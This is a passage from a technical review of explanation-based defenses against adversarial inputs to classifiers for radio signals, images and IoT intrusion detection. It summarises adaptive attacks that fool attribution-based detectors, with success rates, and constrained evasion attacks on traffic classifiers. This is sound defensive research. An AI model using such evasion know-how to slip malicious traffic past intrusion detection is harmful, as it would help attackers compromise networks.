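In *Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2025) use attributions to decide which parts of a radio signal to delete. Their classifier identifies the signal's modulation, which is the way the transmitter encodes data in the wave. Receivers use such classifiers to monitor the radio spectrum, including the parts that IoT devices use. Each input has two values at each of 128 points in time, and the classifier distinguishes 11 types of modulation.

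Because the attributions satisfy completeness, an attack that lowers the classifier's confidence in the correct class must also lower the sum of that class's attributions. Dong and colleagues found that as PGD became stronger, more of the 128 points changed from positive to negative attributions. Deleting the most negative points might therefore undo some of the attack's effect.

In the three-feature linear example, zeroing the one feature with a negative attribution restores the altered flow's correct label, but it would also cause a false alarm on a benign flow with the same values. The defender can't tell whether a negative attribution is harmful without knowing the flow's true class.

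Dong and colleagues get around this by using signals whose modulation they already know:

1. A separate neural network, which uses no attributions, decides whether a signal has been attacked. Signals that pass go to the original classifier.
2. The defender computes Shapley values for 330 attacked signals with known labels. The method is expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines.
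3. The defender adds up the attributions at each of the 128 points over all 330 signals and marks the most negative points.
4. The defender deletes those points from every attacked signal and fine-tunes a copy of the classifier on 2,000 attacked signals shortened in the same way.

They remove only the most harmful points because a point that hurts the recognition of one type of modulation may help with another.

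At the strongest setting (ε = 0.1), the defence improved accuracy over the undefended classifier by about 25 percentage points against FGSM, 51 against BIM and 34 against PGD. Against a weaker BIM attack (ε = 0.025), the gain was about 15 points. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, the defence beat adversarial training and a method based on random noise by more than 20 points.

Accuracy on clean signals should fall only slightly. The first network recognised about 97% of them as clean, and these are handled exactly as before. Even if the new classifier got all the others wrong, accuracy would fall by only about three points. These figures come from fairly strong signals, with a signal-to-noise ratio above 7 decibels, and noisier reception could make clean and attacked signals harder to separate.

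Unlike Ojo and colleagues, Dong and colleagues tested their system without the attribution step. Fine-tuning on attacked signals without deleting any points gave clearly lower accuracy, and the gap grew as the attack became stronger. This is good evidence that deleting points helps, but not that Shapley values are needed to choose them. Deleting the same number of random points might also disrupt the attack, but Dong and colleagues did not test this either.

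The method also depends on the attacker altering the known signals in the same way as the others. An attacker who recognised the known signals could leave them alone, and the defender would then not learn which points to delete. Having fewer known signals is less of a problem, since with 40 instead of 330, accuracy against PGD stayed almost the same up to an ε of 0.075 and fell by about 8.7% at 0.1.

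### Training against suspicious attributions

Attribution-aware refinement changes how the classifier learns. Wang, Nayyem and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability-Guided Defense*, train an image classifier, use LIME to find features that it should not rely on, and retrain it to rely on them less. They flag a feature if it meets any of three conditions:

- LIME gives it a large attribution, but a larger, well-trained reference network does not treat it as important.
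- The classifier's output changes steeply with it.
- Its attribution varies a lot when the input changes slightly.

The retraining sets flagged features to zero in the training images, adds a penalty on the classifier's slope along them, and includes FGSM images. The combined loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \frac{\lambda}{|F|}\sum_{j \in F}\left\|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_j}\right\|^2 ,$$

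where F is the set of flagged features, the first term is the ordinary training loss and the second is the loss on FGSM images. After each round, Wang and colleagues compute the LIME attributions again and update F.

The clean accuracies in the table come from an earlier paper on the same method, Nayyem, Rakin and Wang's *Bridging Interpretability and Robustness Using LIME-Guided Model Refinement* (2024).

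| Test images | CIFAR-10, before | CIFAR-10, after | CIFAR-100, before | CIFAR-100, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 87% | 85% | 61% | 55% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.01 | 54% | 73% | 30% | 44% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.03 | 22% | 50% | 11% | 25% |
| PGD, ε = 0.01 | 44% | 71% | 23% | 42% |

Wang and colleagues say that their method improves robustness "without compromising clean accuracy", but they give no figures for clean accuracy. Their FGSM results match those of the 2024 paper to two decimal places, so they probably used the same models, which lost two points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and six on CIFAR-100.

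The biggest weakness is that the retraining includes ordinary adversarial training, which improves robustness without any attributions, and the comparison is with an undefended classifier. The conclusion mentions ablation studies, which would remove one component at a time, but the paper does not report any. Nayyem and colleagues report that the refined network had 39% accuracy against PGD on CIFAR-10 with an ε of 0.03. Mądry and colleagues' larger, adversarially trained network had 46% at about the same ε. LIME may have helped, but a fair test would compare the refined network with the same network trained on FGSM images alone.

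Another set of results is hard to believe. On CIFAR-10-C, which contains photographs with added noise, blur or fog, the refined network averaged 87% accuracy under FGSM with an ε of 0.01. Its accuracy was 73% on the original photographs under the same attack, and Nayyem and colleagues report about 70% on the corrupted photographs without an attack. These figures are very unlikely to come from a single network, and the one that reached 87% may have been trained on corrupted photographs.

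Wang and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the change an attacker needs to flip the label. The bound leaves out the flagged features because it assumes that retraining has made the slopes along them very small. This makes it too optimistic when there are many flagged features, since small slopes add up. If 1,000 flagged pixel values each have a slope of 0.001, moving all of them by ε shifts the score as much as moving one feature with a slope of 1 by ε.

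Flagging a feature for the whole dataset might make more sense for network traffic than for images, because a column of flow features always means the same thing, while a pixel can show a wheel in one photograph and sky in the next. But the defender would need a trustworthy reference model for traffic.

### The cost of dropping features

The simplest way to harden an IDS is to drop the features that an attacker can easily change. ElShehaby and Matrawy (2024), in *A Novel Perturb-ability Score*, rate features by how easily an attacker could change them through real traffic. They use rules about networks instead of attributions. Each feature gets five marks between 0 and 1, and its score is their geometric mean:

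$$PS = \sqrt[5]{p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4\,p_5}.$$

A feature's total is 0 if any of its marks is 0. The first mark is 0 for features such as the protocol or destination port, which an attacker cannot change without breaking the connection. The other marks are lower for features that have few possible values, correlate with many other features, describe only the server's replies, or average over the whole flow.

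For example, a feature with hundreds of possible values and one correlated feature might get marks of 1, 1, 0.75, 1 and 1, for a score of 0.94. Average packet length, with three correlated features, might get 1, 1, 0.56, 1 and 0.5, for a score of 0.78. ElShehaby and Matrawy classify a feature as highly changeable if it scores 0.87 or higher. That threshold includes 18 of the 47 features in UNSW-NB15 and 31 of the 88 in a corrected version of CSE-CIC-IDS2018, two general network datasets.

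The defender can retrain the IDS without these features, or keep the trained model and replace their values with a constant such as the training average. Either way, the classifier's output no longer depends on the original values, so an attacker can't affect it by changing them. ElShehaby and Matrawy report that their models kept "solid detection performance" without the highly changeable features.

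Features that attackers can easily change may also carry evidence of real intrusions. Packet timing is easy to change, for example, but regular timing may reveal a script that guesses passwords. If the defender drops timing as a feature, an attacker no longer needs to disguise it.

Changing a feature can also make an attack less effective. Lowering the packet rate weakens a flood, but someone stealing a small file loses little by slowing down. Packet rate is therefore much more reliable for detecting floods than quiet theft, but the score gives each feature one value for all network attacks.

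Dropping changeable features also makes the classifier rely more on the remaining ones, such as ports and addresses. ElShehaby and Matrawy convert destination addresses into regions to keep performance high with fewer features. They note that a model given raw addresses may learn which addresses appeared in the training data instead of what an attack looks like. Regions reduce this risk, but a model could still learn where the machines in a particular test network were located.

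Attributions could help select features by estimating how much each one contributes on clean data. In Sharma and colleagues' classifier, the time between packets mattered little on clean inputs but a great deal under attack, so dropping it might remove something that attacks exploit with little loss of accuracy. But that ranking is an average over malicious traffic, which in CIC-IoT2023 is mostly floods, so a feature with a low average could still be the main evidence for a rare attack.

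A defender can check for this by comparing the detection rate for each kind of network attack before and after dropping a feature. Overall accuracy would not reveal the loss, because an IDS could miss every password-guessing attempt in CIC-IoT2023 and still label nearly all rows correctly.

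## Attackers who know about the detector

An adaptive attacker tries to evade a detector that checks attributions by finding an input that the classifier gets wrong but whose attributions look normal. Most of the detectors described so far, including the SHAP autoencoder, have not been tested against such an attacker.

In the three-feature linear example, suppose a detector flags any flow whose second attribution is below −0.8. The FGSM step gave that feature an attribution of −0.9, so the detector catches the resulting flow. But the flow (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) is also within the bound of ε = 0.4. Its score is −0.1, so the classifier labels it benign, and its second attribution is only −0.6, so the detector doesn't flag it. A test that used only FGSM would never produce this flow. Security depends on the worst input an attacker could find, which a detection rate against a fixed attack doesn't measure.

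### Attributions can be manipulated

As Sarpong and Commey note, researchers have repeatedly shown that an attacker can produce almost any attribution map while barely changing the prediction. Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training*, mention an image whose explanation spelled out "This explanation is manipulated" while its predicted class stayed the same.

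The opposite case, a wrong label with a normal-looking explanation, is more dangerous for a detector. Hahnemann and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with GradCAM, a method that uses a network's last convolutional layer to mark the important regions of an image. Their attack changed no pixel value by more than 8/255. It made an undefended network misclassify every test image, while the average squared change in the explanations was 0.001 or less, compared with 0.061 for an ordinary attack. A detector that relied on GradCAM alone would have had almost no change to detect.

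To evade the detector, an attacker only needs attributions that look typical of the class the classifier now predicts. SHAP and integrated gradients should be harder to manipulate because they satisfy completeness, meaning their attributions sum to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output. The attributions therefore have to change when the output does, but they may still look typical of the new class.

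### PASA under an adaptive attack

PASA measures how much a little noise changes an input's raw class scores and its attributions. Bhusal and colleagues attacked their own detector on the CIFAR-10 ResNet, using 1,000 images for each attack. The attacks made the altered image resemble the clean one in its attributions, raw scores or both, while keeping the wrong label.

| Target besides the classifier | Images misclassified | PASA's AUC | Time per image |
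|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary PGD) | 100% | 0.98 | 0.065 s |
| Attributions | 100% | 0.75 | 26.21 s |
| Raw scores | 100% | 0.76 | 0.32 s |
| Both | 100% | 0.69 | 28.33 s |

Bhusal and colleagues conclude that PASA remains competitive. The full attack took more than 400 times as long as PGD, and PASA still did better than guessing. It also outperformed the four competing detectors on the same images, although the attack targeted only PASA. The best of those four, U-LOO, had an AUC of 0.59. The attributions were somewhat resistant to manipulation, since the important regions of the altered and clean images overlapped by only 43% on average.

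An AUC of 0.69 is much weaker than it may seem. Bhusal and colleagues give no detection rates for the adaptive attacks, but a rough estimate is possible if we assume that the scores of clean and adversarial images follow two bell curves of equal width. At a false positive rate of 1%, a detector with an AUC of 0.98 would then catch about 72% of adversarial images, while one with an AUC of 0.69 would catch about 5%.

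The extra computing time is also a weak form of protection, because an attacker can prepare inputs in advance and share the work between machines. Targeting the raw scores alone caused most of the damage, lowering the AUC to 0.76, and took a third of a second per image. At that rate, 10,000 inputs would take less than an hour, compared with more than three days for the full attack. The full attack changed the images only slightly more than ordinary PGD did, with an average change of length 2.7 compared with 2.6.

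PASA's worst result, 0.69, is best read as an upper limit on how well it does against an informed attacker. PASA measures how much attributions and scores change when noise is added, and none of the attacks targeted that change directly. They instead made the attributions and scores resemble those of the clean image.

All of this was done on images. For network traffic, where PASA's AUC was 0.97 to 0.99, Bhusal and colleagues ran only non-adaptive attacks. The result of an adaptive test is hard to predict. An attacker can adjust far fewer values in a row of flow features than the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image, and the constraints of real packets limit the changes further. But with a two-class classifier, PASA has only two raw scores to check instead of ten.

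### ML-LOO with the detector exposed

ML-LOO flags images as adversarial based on the spread of their leave-one-out attributions. Yang and colleagues tested three versions on CIFAR-10 against an attacker who knew everything about the detector. They set each threshold for a 5% false positive rate.

| Detector | Images that fooled both classifier and detector | Average length of the change |
|---|---|---|
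| None | 100% (classifier only) | 0.31 |
| Standard deviation, output layer | 93% | 0.43 |
| Standard deviation, several layers | 52% | 1.23 |
| Interquartile range, several layers | 36% | 1.07 |

Attributions from the middle layers clearly made the attack harder. Even so, 36% of attacks got past the strongest version of the detector, compared with about 2% of ordinary Carlini-Wagner images on the same network at the same false positive rate.

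The advantage of the interquartile range may not be real. Gradient-based attacks can't target it directly, so Yang and colleagues approximated it with the standard deviation, which works well only if the attributions roughly follow a bell curve. With this approximation, 78% of the generated images fooled the detector, compared with 100% for the versions that use the standard deviation. The attack may have failed more often because the approximation was poor, in which case 52% is a safer estimate of what an informed attacker could achieve.

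Yang and colleagues also point out that successful changes had to be more than three times as large as before. These changes were still fairly small. The ordinary PGD images in Bhusal and colleagues' test, also on CIFAR-10, had an average change of 2.6, which is more than twice as large if both teams used the same pixel scale.

### Several explanation methods at once

*ExAD* (Vardhan, Liu and colleagues, 2021) makes the attacker's task harder by checking five explanations of the same decision, using two families of methods. Integrated gradients and gradient-times-input, which multiplies each input value by the model's gradient for that value, both use gradients. Layer-wise relevance propagation, guided backpropagation and pattern attribution pass the output score back through the network, each by its own rules.

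ExAD trains a small neural network for each class and each explanation method to distinguish normal explanations from abnormal ones. With five methods, a classifier with ten classes needs 50 networks. ExAD flags an input if any of the five networks for the predicted class classifies its explanation as abnormal. A second version uses autoencoders trained only on clean inputs.

Both versions caught 98% to 100% of successful adversarial images from six ordinary attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), with false positive rates of 0.6% to 1.1%. Each detection rate comes from at most 100 images.

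Vardhan and colleagues then gave the attacker full knowledge of the first version. The attacker manipulated one explanation method at a time, trying to produce an explanation typical of the wrong class, which completeness does not rule out. The table shows how many of the resulting images ExAD detected, averaged over the three datasets.

| Explanation method attacked | Images detected |
|---|---|
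| Pattern attribution | 88.6% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 90.1% |
| Guided backpropagation | 91.6% |
| Gradient-times-input | 98.9% |
| Integrated gradients | 99.7% |

The ensemble was far more robust than its individual members. When the attacker targeted gradient-times-input, the network that checks that method caught only 19% of the images. The share of images that escaped the whole ensemble still rose from at most 2% to as much as 11%. The result for integrated gradients is less certain because attacking it took about 500 seconds per image and Vardhan and colleagues tried it on images from only one of the six attacks.

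ExAD's five explanation methods fall into two families, and an attack on one method can also fool another in the same family. When the attacker targeted relevance propagation, the check on guided backpropagation caught only 18% of images. Manipulation carried over much less between families. When the attacker targeted either gradient method, each check in the other family still caught more than 85%. ExAD is therefore closer to two independent checks than to five, and its strength depends on how hard it is to fool both families together.

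Vardhan and colleagues tried two ways of attacking all five methods at once. One had no more effect than attacking a single method, and the other made little progress on the explanations and often ran out of memory. They conclude that such an attack is quite difficult. They may be right, but each method needed different settings, and a more patient attacker might find a combination that works. They also did not run the adaptive test on the autoencoder version, the one most like the SHAP autoencoder for IoT traffic.

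Vardhan and colleagues note that small changes can make an explanation abnormal without affecting the predicted class. An informed attacker could therefore also set off alarms on inputs that the classifier labels correctly.

### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

A failed attack doesn't prove that no better attack exists, so it would help to know how much robustness a detector could plausibly have. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021; published at ICML 2022) provides a way to check. It treats the classifier and detector as one system that either labels an input or rejects it. The system is robust at a clean input x if it labels x correctly and, for every altered input within distance ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects the input.

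Anyone with such a system can build a classifier that never rejects anything:

1. Give the input z to the system. If the system accepts it, use its label.
2. If the system rejects z, search for an accepted point z′ within ε/2 of z, and use the label of z′.

Suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to reach z. The search cannot fail, because x itself is an accepted point within ε/2 of z. And whichever accepted point it finds, the triangle inequality gives

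$$d(x,z') \;\le\; d(x,z) + d(z,z') \;\le\; \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2} + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2} \;=\; \varepsilon .$$

The system is robust up to ε, so it cannot have accepted z′ with a wrong label. The new classifier therefore labels z correctly. If a detector is robust to changes of size ε, there is a classifier robust to changes of size ε/2.

Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. If a sender repeats every bit three times, the receiver can detect up to two errors in each group of three but correct only one.

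The classifier may be far too slow to use, because finding a point the detector accepts means searching an irregularly shaped region of input space. But it needs no more training data than the detector did. Tramèr argues that the known limits on robust classifiers seem to come from a shortage of data rather than computing power. If so, a slow classifier with unprecedented robustness would be nearly as surprising as a fast one.

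Conversely, a classifier that is robust to ε/2 can be turned into a slow detector that is robust to ε. The detector rejects any input with a differently labelled point within ε/2, so it also rejects clean inputs close to a decision boundary.

### What very strong claims imply

To compare published detectors with classifiers, Tramèr adds up the ways in which a detector can fail:

$$\text{robust error} \;\le\; \text{FPR} + \text{FNR} + \text{error on clean inputs},$$

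where FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector misses. This treats the results on the attacks that were tested as if they held for all attacks of the same size.

For 12 of 14 published detectors, the implied classifier was more robust than any known at the time. One CIFAR-10 detector implied 75% accuracy against changes of length up to 1.45, while the best real classifier had 30%. Either these detectors represented an unnoticed breakthrough in classification, or stronger attacks would defeat them. Other researchers later broke many of them. The attribution-masking test of Jha and colleagues was one of the two exceptions, with an implied accuracy of 30% on ImageNet, below the 55% of existing classifiers.

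The same check applies to ExAD. The autoencoder version accepted and correctly labelled about 84% of clean CIFAR-10 images, and it caught every successful BIM image with an ε of 0.3. If that held for every attack of this size, it would imply that a classifier exists with about 84% accuracy against changes of 0.15 per pixel value. The CIFAR-10 classifier in Tramèr's comparison had 44% accuracy against changes of about 0.05. Vardhan and colleagues do not claim such robustness, and their own adaptive test of the other version found attacks that it missed. Still, the calculation shows that a perfect score against BIM is weak evidence of robustness to other attacks of the same size.

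Adaptive tests can also be too weak. Tramèr describes a detector for MNIST that reportedly missed at most 5% of adaptive attacks, at a false positive rate of up to 20%. The attacker could change an image by a distance of up to 8.9, more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest example of a different digit. Such an attacker could turn one digit into another, so the attack in the test must have been far weaker than the strongest one possible.

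Certified defences, which have a mathematical proof of robustness, fit the theory closely. One certified classifier for CIFAR-10 had 39% accuracy against changes of up to 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% against changes of up to 8/255. On this evidence, letting a defence reject inputs roughly doubles the size of the change it can handle. This is a useful gain, but much smaller than many papers on detection suggest.

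The check is harder to apply to IoT traffic. Sharma and colleagues do not report the ε at which they measured miss rates below 1%, and traffic classifiers seem to have no equally well-tested robustness results for comparison. The proof also needs a true distance, which must be the same in both directions. An attacker who can add packets to a flow but not remove them can make changes in only one direction, which does not meet this requirement.

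### Adversarial training as a reply

One defense is to make the classifier itself harder to manipulate. Hahnemann and colleagues compared three standard forms of adversarial training with methods designed to protect explanations. Their attackers knew the trained model, and the researchers tuned the attacks separately for each model. The table compares the undefended network's results with the range of results for the three standard methods.

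| | Undefended | Standard adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 91.9% | 74.6–79.8% |
| Accuracy under an ordinary attack | 4.9% | 41–49% |
| Accuracy under an attack that preserves the explanation | 0% | 31–38% |
| Explanations forced into a chosen shape, with the label kept | 99.8% | 0.1–0.3% |
| Average change in the explanation under an ordinary attack | 0.061 | 0.034–0.035 |

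Standard adversarial training almost completely stopped the attacker from forcing an explanation into a chosen shape, in this case a square. The specialised methods were usually no better, and training against attacks on explanations took about six times as long. Hahnemann and colleagues reported that accuracy on clean inputs fell by 5 to 22 percentage points across all the methods they tested, and by 12 to 17 points for the three standard ones.

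This helps an analyst who reads the explanations more than it helps a detector, which needs adversarial inputs to have unusual attributions. After adversarial training, an ordinary attack changed the explanations only about half as much. An attacker who tried to preserve the explanation still did well. The trained networks mislabelled 62% to 69% of images under this attack, including the 20% to 25% they got wrong without it, and the explanations changed by less than 0.02 on average. Adversarial training helps mainly by making the classifier harder to fool.

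The study covers one small network, one image dataset and GradCAM, which works only on convolutional networks. The feedforward classifiers that many intrusion detection systems use would need a different explanation method. They could also lose much more or much less clean accuracy, and a 12-point loss would be hard to accept in a system that labels thousands of flows an hour.

### A guarantee for finding altered features

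EnsembleSHAP, published in March 2026, offers a mathematical guarantee instead of a test against chosen attacks. Wang and Jia (2026), in *EnsembleSHAP*, designed it for classifiers that use the random subspace method. Such a classifier hides most of the input at random, labels what remains, repeats this many times and takes a majority vote. For an input with d features, the attribution of feature i for the winning label ŷ is

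$$\alpha_i = \frac{1}{d}\,\Pr\big(h(z)=\hat{y} \,\big|\, i \in z\big),$$

where z is a random subset of the features and h(z) is the label that the underlying model gives it. In other words, the method looks at the subsets that contain feature i and counts how many voted for the winner. The attributions add up to the winner's share of the vote.

This makes an altered feature hard to hide, because the attacker can influence only the subsets that contain it. Suppose a text has 100 words, each subset keeps 20 of them, and the attacker replaces one word. That word appears in 20% of the subsets. If the other 80% split 55 to 45 in favour of the correct label, they give the wrong label 36% of all votes. To win, the wrong label must get more than 14 of the remaining 20 percentage points, so more than 70% of the subsets with the altered word must vote for it. This gives the word an attribution above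 0.0070, while the average for all words is only about 0.0050 if the vote is close.

Wang and Jia prove that if an attacker flips the label by changing at most T features, at least a certain number of the changed features must be among the e features with the highest attributions. This number depends on the input. It grows when the defender inspects more of the top features and shrinks when the attacker can change more features. The guarantee relies on voting shares estimated from random samples, so it holds with a chosen confidence, which was 99% in the main experiments.

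EnsembleSHAP's guarantee covers only locating changes to an input. Every input, even a clean one, has some features with the highest attributions, so finding them doesn't show whether anyone has tampered with the input. The method is most useful once there is another reason for suspicion.

Wang and Jia certified the method on three text datasets: sentences from film reviews, longer film reviews and news articles. In a separate test without a guarantee, they planted trigger words that made the classifier give a wrong label. On the longer reviews, the five words that EnsembleSHAP gave the highest attributions included 89% of the trigger words, compared with 49% for Shapley values. The comparison somewhat favours EnsembleSHAP, because Wang and Jia computed Shapley values for the underlying model instead of the full voting system, which would have taken too long.

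The attributions add only about 0.03 seconds because they reuse votes that the classifier has already collected. Collecting those votes takes most of the computation. Wang and Jia used 1,000 model calls per input for ordinary predictions and 10,000 for certification, hiding 80% of the words each time. An owner whose classifier does not already work this way would have to replace it.

The guarantee also holds only when the attacker changes a limited number of features, though each can change by any amount. That suits text, where an attacker may replace a few words, but FGSM and PGD usually alter nearly every flow feature. Even a simple change to real traffic can affect several features. Padding the packets, for example, raises their total size, average length and maximum length. If a classifier kept 8 of the 39 features in each subset, an attacker who changed 5 features could influence about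 70% of the votes.

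## Perturbations that are possible in real traffic and sensor data

Most experiments on adversarial inputs let the attacker edit each number in a row of flow features separately, as FGSM and PGD do. An attacker who sends real packets has less freedom, because changing one feature also changes others. An edited row may therefore fool a classifier even though no sequence of packets could produce it. Realisable perturbations are changes that an attacker could make with real packets or a real physical process, and they are the only ones a deployed defence will face.

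### A flow that could not exist

Suppose a flow has 10 packets and 6,000 bytes, so its average packet size is 600 bytes. An attack on the feature row changes each number by 5% in whichever direction helps the attacker most, for example by raising the packet count and the average while lowering the total. In the last column of the table, the attacker instead sends one extra 60-byte packet, which is possible in real traffic.

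| | Original flow | Row edited by 5% | One small packet added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packets | 10 | 10.5 | 11 |
| Total bytes | 6,000 | 5,700 | 6,060 |
| Average size in the row | 600 | 630 | 551 |
| Total divided by packets | 600 | 543 | 551 |

A real flow can't contain half a packet, and its average packet size must equal its total bytes divided by its packet count. If that division gives 543 bytes, a recorded average of 630 is impossible. A program can check this without an explanation method or training data. Adding one packet to a ten-packet flow passes the same check, but it also raises the count by 10% and, in this example, lowers the average by 8%, whether or not those changes help the attacker.

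A defender has to derive such rules from the scripts that compute the features. In CIC-IoT2023, for instance, the values are averages over a window, so a fractional count is not suspicious in itself.

Even a point halfway between two real flows can be impossible. Moving the original flow (10 packets, 6,000 bytes, an average of 600 bytes per packet) halfway towards one with 2 packets, 200 bytes and an average of 100 gives a row with 6 packets, 3,100 bytes and an average of 350. The average should be about 517, which is 3,100 divided by 6. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) uses a similar attack, which moves malicious flows towards the average benign flow. By the paper's own account, its constraints rule out only trivially infeasible changes. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) applies five attacks with no validity rules. According to the paper, changes that break the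 links between features produce records that no real flow could generate.

### What an attacker can change

*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) summarises four requirements that Pierazzi and colleagues set out for attacks on real objects. The attacker must have some way to make the change, the altered object must still do its job, the change must survive preprocessing, and the result must be plausible. The timing attack that Bunzel and Siwakoti tested largely failed the preprocessing requirement.

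Pierazzi and colleagues also describe side-effect features, which change because the attacker changed something else. One example is the lower average in the table's last column. Because of these effects, success rates measured on feature rows systematically overestimate what attackers could achieve in practice.

Realisable changes can also be larger than the ones researchers usually test. *PLAA* (2026) argues that for malicious traffic, obeying protocol rules matters more than staying close to the original. A flood attack can double its packet count and still work, so a small ε may exclude changes that are easy to make. The value of ε can also be misleading when features are measured on a standardised logarithmic scale, as in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*. In that study, an ε of 0.05 lets the attacker multiply a typical modifiable feature by about 1.18, and the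 largest ε tested, 0.5, raises the factor to about 5.

That study limits the attacker to 42 features because attackers control what their own machine sends and when, but not how the victim answers. *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) handles the arithmetic more directly by changing five basic quantities (the packets and bytes in each direction and the flow's duration) and recalculating the features that depend on them. This keeps the row consistent, but the attacker may still be unable to produce it, because two of the five quantities describe traffic coming back from the victim. An attacker who sends more requests will usually get more replies, but can't set their number and size at will.

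### How much detection depends on impossible rows

The strong results of Sharma and colleagues' SHAP autoencoder and of PASA on traffic both come from tests with attacks that edited feature values directly. An unknown share of the detections may therefore depend on edited values that are arithmetically inconsistent with other features.

An autoencoder that has learned how the attributions of packet count, total and average vary together should reconstruct those attributions poorly when the three features are inconsistent. That would count as detection, even though the simple consistency check finds the same fault.

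El-Mahmoud and colleagues' repaired rows suggest that impossible values are only part of the explanation, since the attributions still shifted a lot after the repair. However, they measured the shift and not a detector's hit rate. An experiment could separate the two:

1. Make adversarial versions of the same malicious flows by editing rows freely, by repairing the edited rows, and by sending altered packets and extracting the features again.
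2. Keep only the versions that the IDS labels benign.
3. Run a consistency check, an autoencoder on the raw features and the attribution detector on all of them, each with the same false positive rate on benign flows.
4. Record and extract unaltered benign flows in the same way as the altered packets, so that the detectors get no credit for noticing the recording process.

If the attribution detector caught the freely edited rows but missed the altered packets, its published detection rate would be a poor measure of how well it detects real attacks. If it caught altered packets that the other two missed, that would be good evidence for using attributions. Nobody seems to have run this comparison on a traffic detector that uses attributions.

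### Constrained attacks on traffic classifiers

Vitorino, Oliveira and Praça (2022), in *Adaptative Perturbation Patterns*, designed an attack that learns what valid traffic looks like. Their adaptative perturbation pattern method (A2PM) needs no gradients, only the list of features and the classifier's predictions. It treats numerical and categorical features differently:

- For a numerical feature, it records the smallest and largest values within each class of network attack. It then adds or subtracts a random 10% to 30% of that range and keeps the result inside it.
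- For categorical features, it swaps in a combination that already occurs in real flows of the same class, while leaving the port and protocol alone.

A2PM repeats this for up to 50 rounds. Vitorino and colleagues tested it on CIC-IDS2017, which represents an office network, and on IoT-23, which contains traffic from IoT devices infected with malware. The table shows the share of malicious flows that each classifier still labelled correctly under an attack meant to make them look benign.

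| Classifier | CIC-IDS2017 | IoT-23 |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Over 99% at first, down by about 15% after one round, very low after 50 | Below 50% only from round 43 |
| Random forest | Over 99% at first, down by about 33% after one round, very low after 50 | Levelled off at about 86% |
| Random forest trained on A2PM examples | 99.91% throughout | Above 99% |

The IoT classifiers may have resisted the attacks better because A2PM had fewer numerical features to change. Only 8 of the 42 features in IoT-23 were numerical, compared with 58 of 83 in CIC-IDS2017. The retrained forests did very well, but they were tested on the same kind of attack they had trained on.

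A2PM avoids some glaring errors, such as assigning a single flow to two destination ports, which an older method, JSMA, did in the same comparison. But A2PM's own published example gives inconsistent packet counts. It alters a flow from Slowloris, a network attack that ties up a web server by holding many connections open. The original flow lasted 109 seconds at 0.0825 packets per second, which makes 9 packets. Its average gap of 13.6 seconds between packets gives 8 gaps, and therefore also 9 packets. The altered flow lasts 119 seconds at 0.0429 packets per second, which makes about 5.1 packets, but its average gap of 19.4 seconds implies about 7.1.

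The method varies each numerical feature separately. Each value stays within a normal range, but the values may not be consistent with each other, so the method's success rates may still be too high. The same concern applies to *Towards Adversarial Realism and Robust Learning for IoT Intrusion Detection and Classification* (2023), which uses A2PM on IoT attacks with up to 30 attempts per flow.

*Security Analysis of IoT Traffic Classification Systems Under Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks* (Li and Zhang, 2026) extends PGD so that each step stays within protocol rules and the device's normal behaviour. The experiments mainly use CIC-IoT2023, split into five-second windows, and each device's flows are in either the training set or the test set, not both. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

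| Training | Any wrong label, ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.10 | Malicious labelled benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 38.4 | 61.2 | 79.5 | 67.9 |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 22.1 | 37.6 | 55.4 | 41.6 |
| Adversarial training with constraints | 9.6 | 17.8 | 28.3 | 14.3 |

In these results, constrained attacks still defeated an undefended classifier most of the time at the two larger values of ε. Training on constrained attacks helped much more than ordinary adversarial training, although the test favoured it by using the same type of attack.

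The exact numbers are doubtful because the paper's tables are inconsistent. The defended model's accuracy at an ε of 0.10 is 70.6% in one table and 90.6% in another. A third table lists attack success rates against it of 11.2% for any wrong label and 7.9% for malicious flows labelled benign.

Li and Zhang also reject inputs that lie far from the traffic patterns the model has learned. This check, which does not use attributions, caught 92.1% of adversarial inputs and wrongly rejected 3.8% of benign traffic. They say that consistency checks typically catch unconstrained attacks. This supports the suspicion about impossible rows, but they inferred it from a two-dimensional plot and did not measure it.

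Evasion is harder in real traffic, but some attacks succeed by changing live packets. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* describes one that predicts the features of a flow while the attacker is still sending it, and uses reinforcement learning to choose the next change. It evaded most of the classifiers tested at least 64.2% of the time.

### Sensor readings that obey physics

In a physical plant, the links between readings come from physics as well as arithmetic. For a tank with floor area A and water level h,

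$$A\,\frac{dh}{dt} = q_{\text{in}} - q_{\text{out}},$$

where the right-hand side is the inflow minus the outflow. If the area is 2 square metres, the inflow is 3 cubic metres an hour and the outlet is closed, the level rises by 2.5 centimetres a minute. An attacker who freezes the level reading for ten minutes creates a gap of 25 centimetres between the reading and what the flow meter implies. Each reading might look normal by itself, but the sequence does not.

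The attacker also has to account for how the controller responds to false readings. In a closed control loop, the controller acts on the readings, and its actions change the next readings. If a false level reading makes it open a valve, the real flow changes, and a perturbation calculated from old recordings may no longer fit the new readings.

Falsifying sensor readings to damage a plant is a cyber-physical attack. It is an adversarial input only if the attacker chooses the false values to make a classifier or anomaly detector err. Most research on attributions in industrial plants covers manipulation that is not designed to fool a model, and examines whether an explanation can help an operator find the right component.

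### Energy-based attribution at a water-treatment plant

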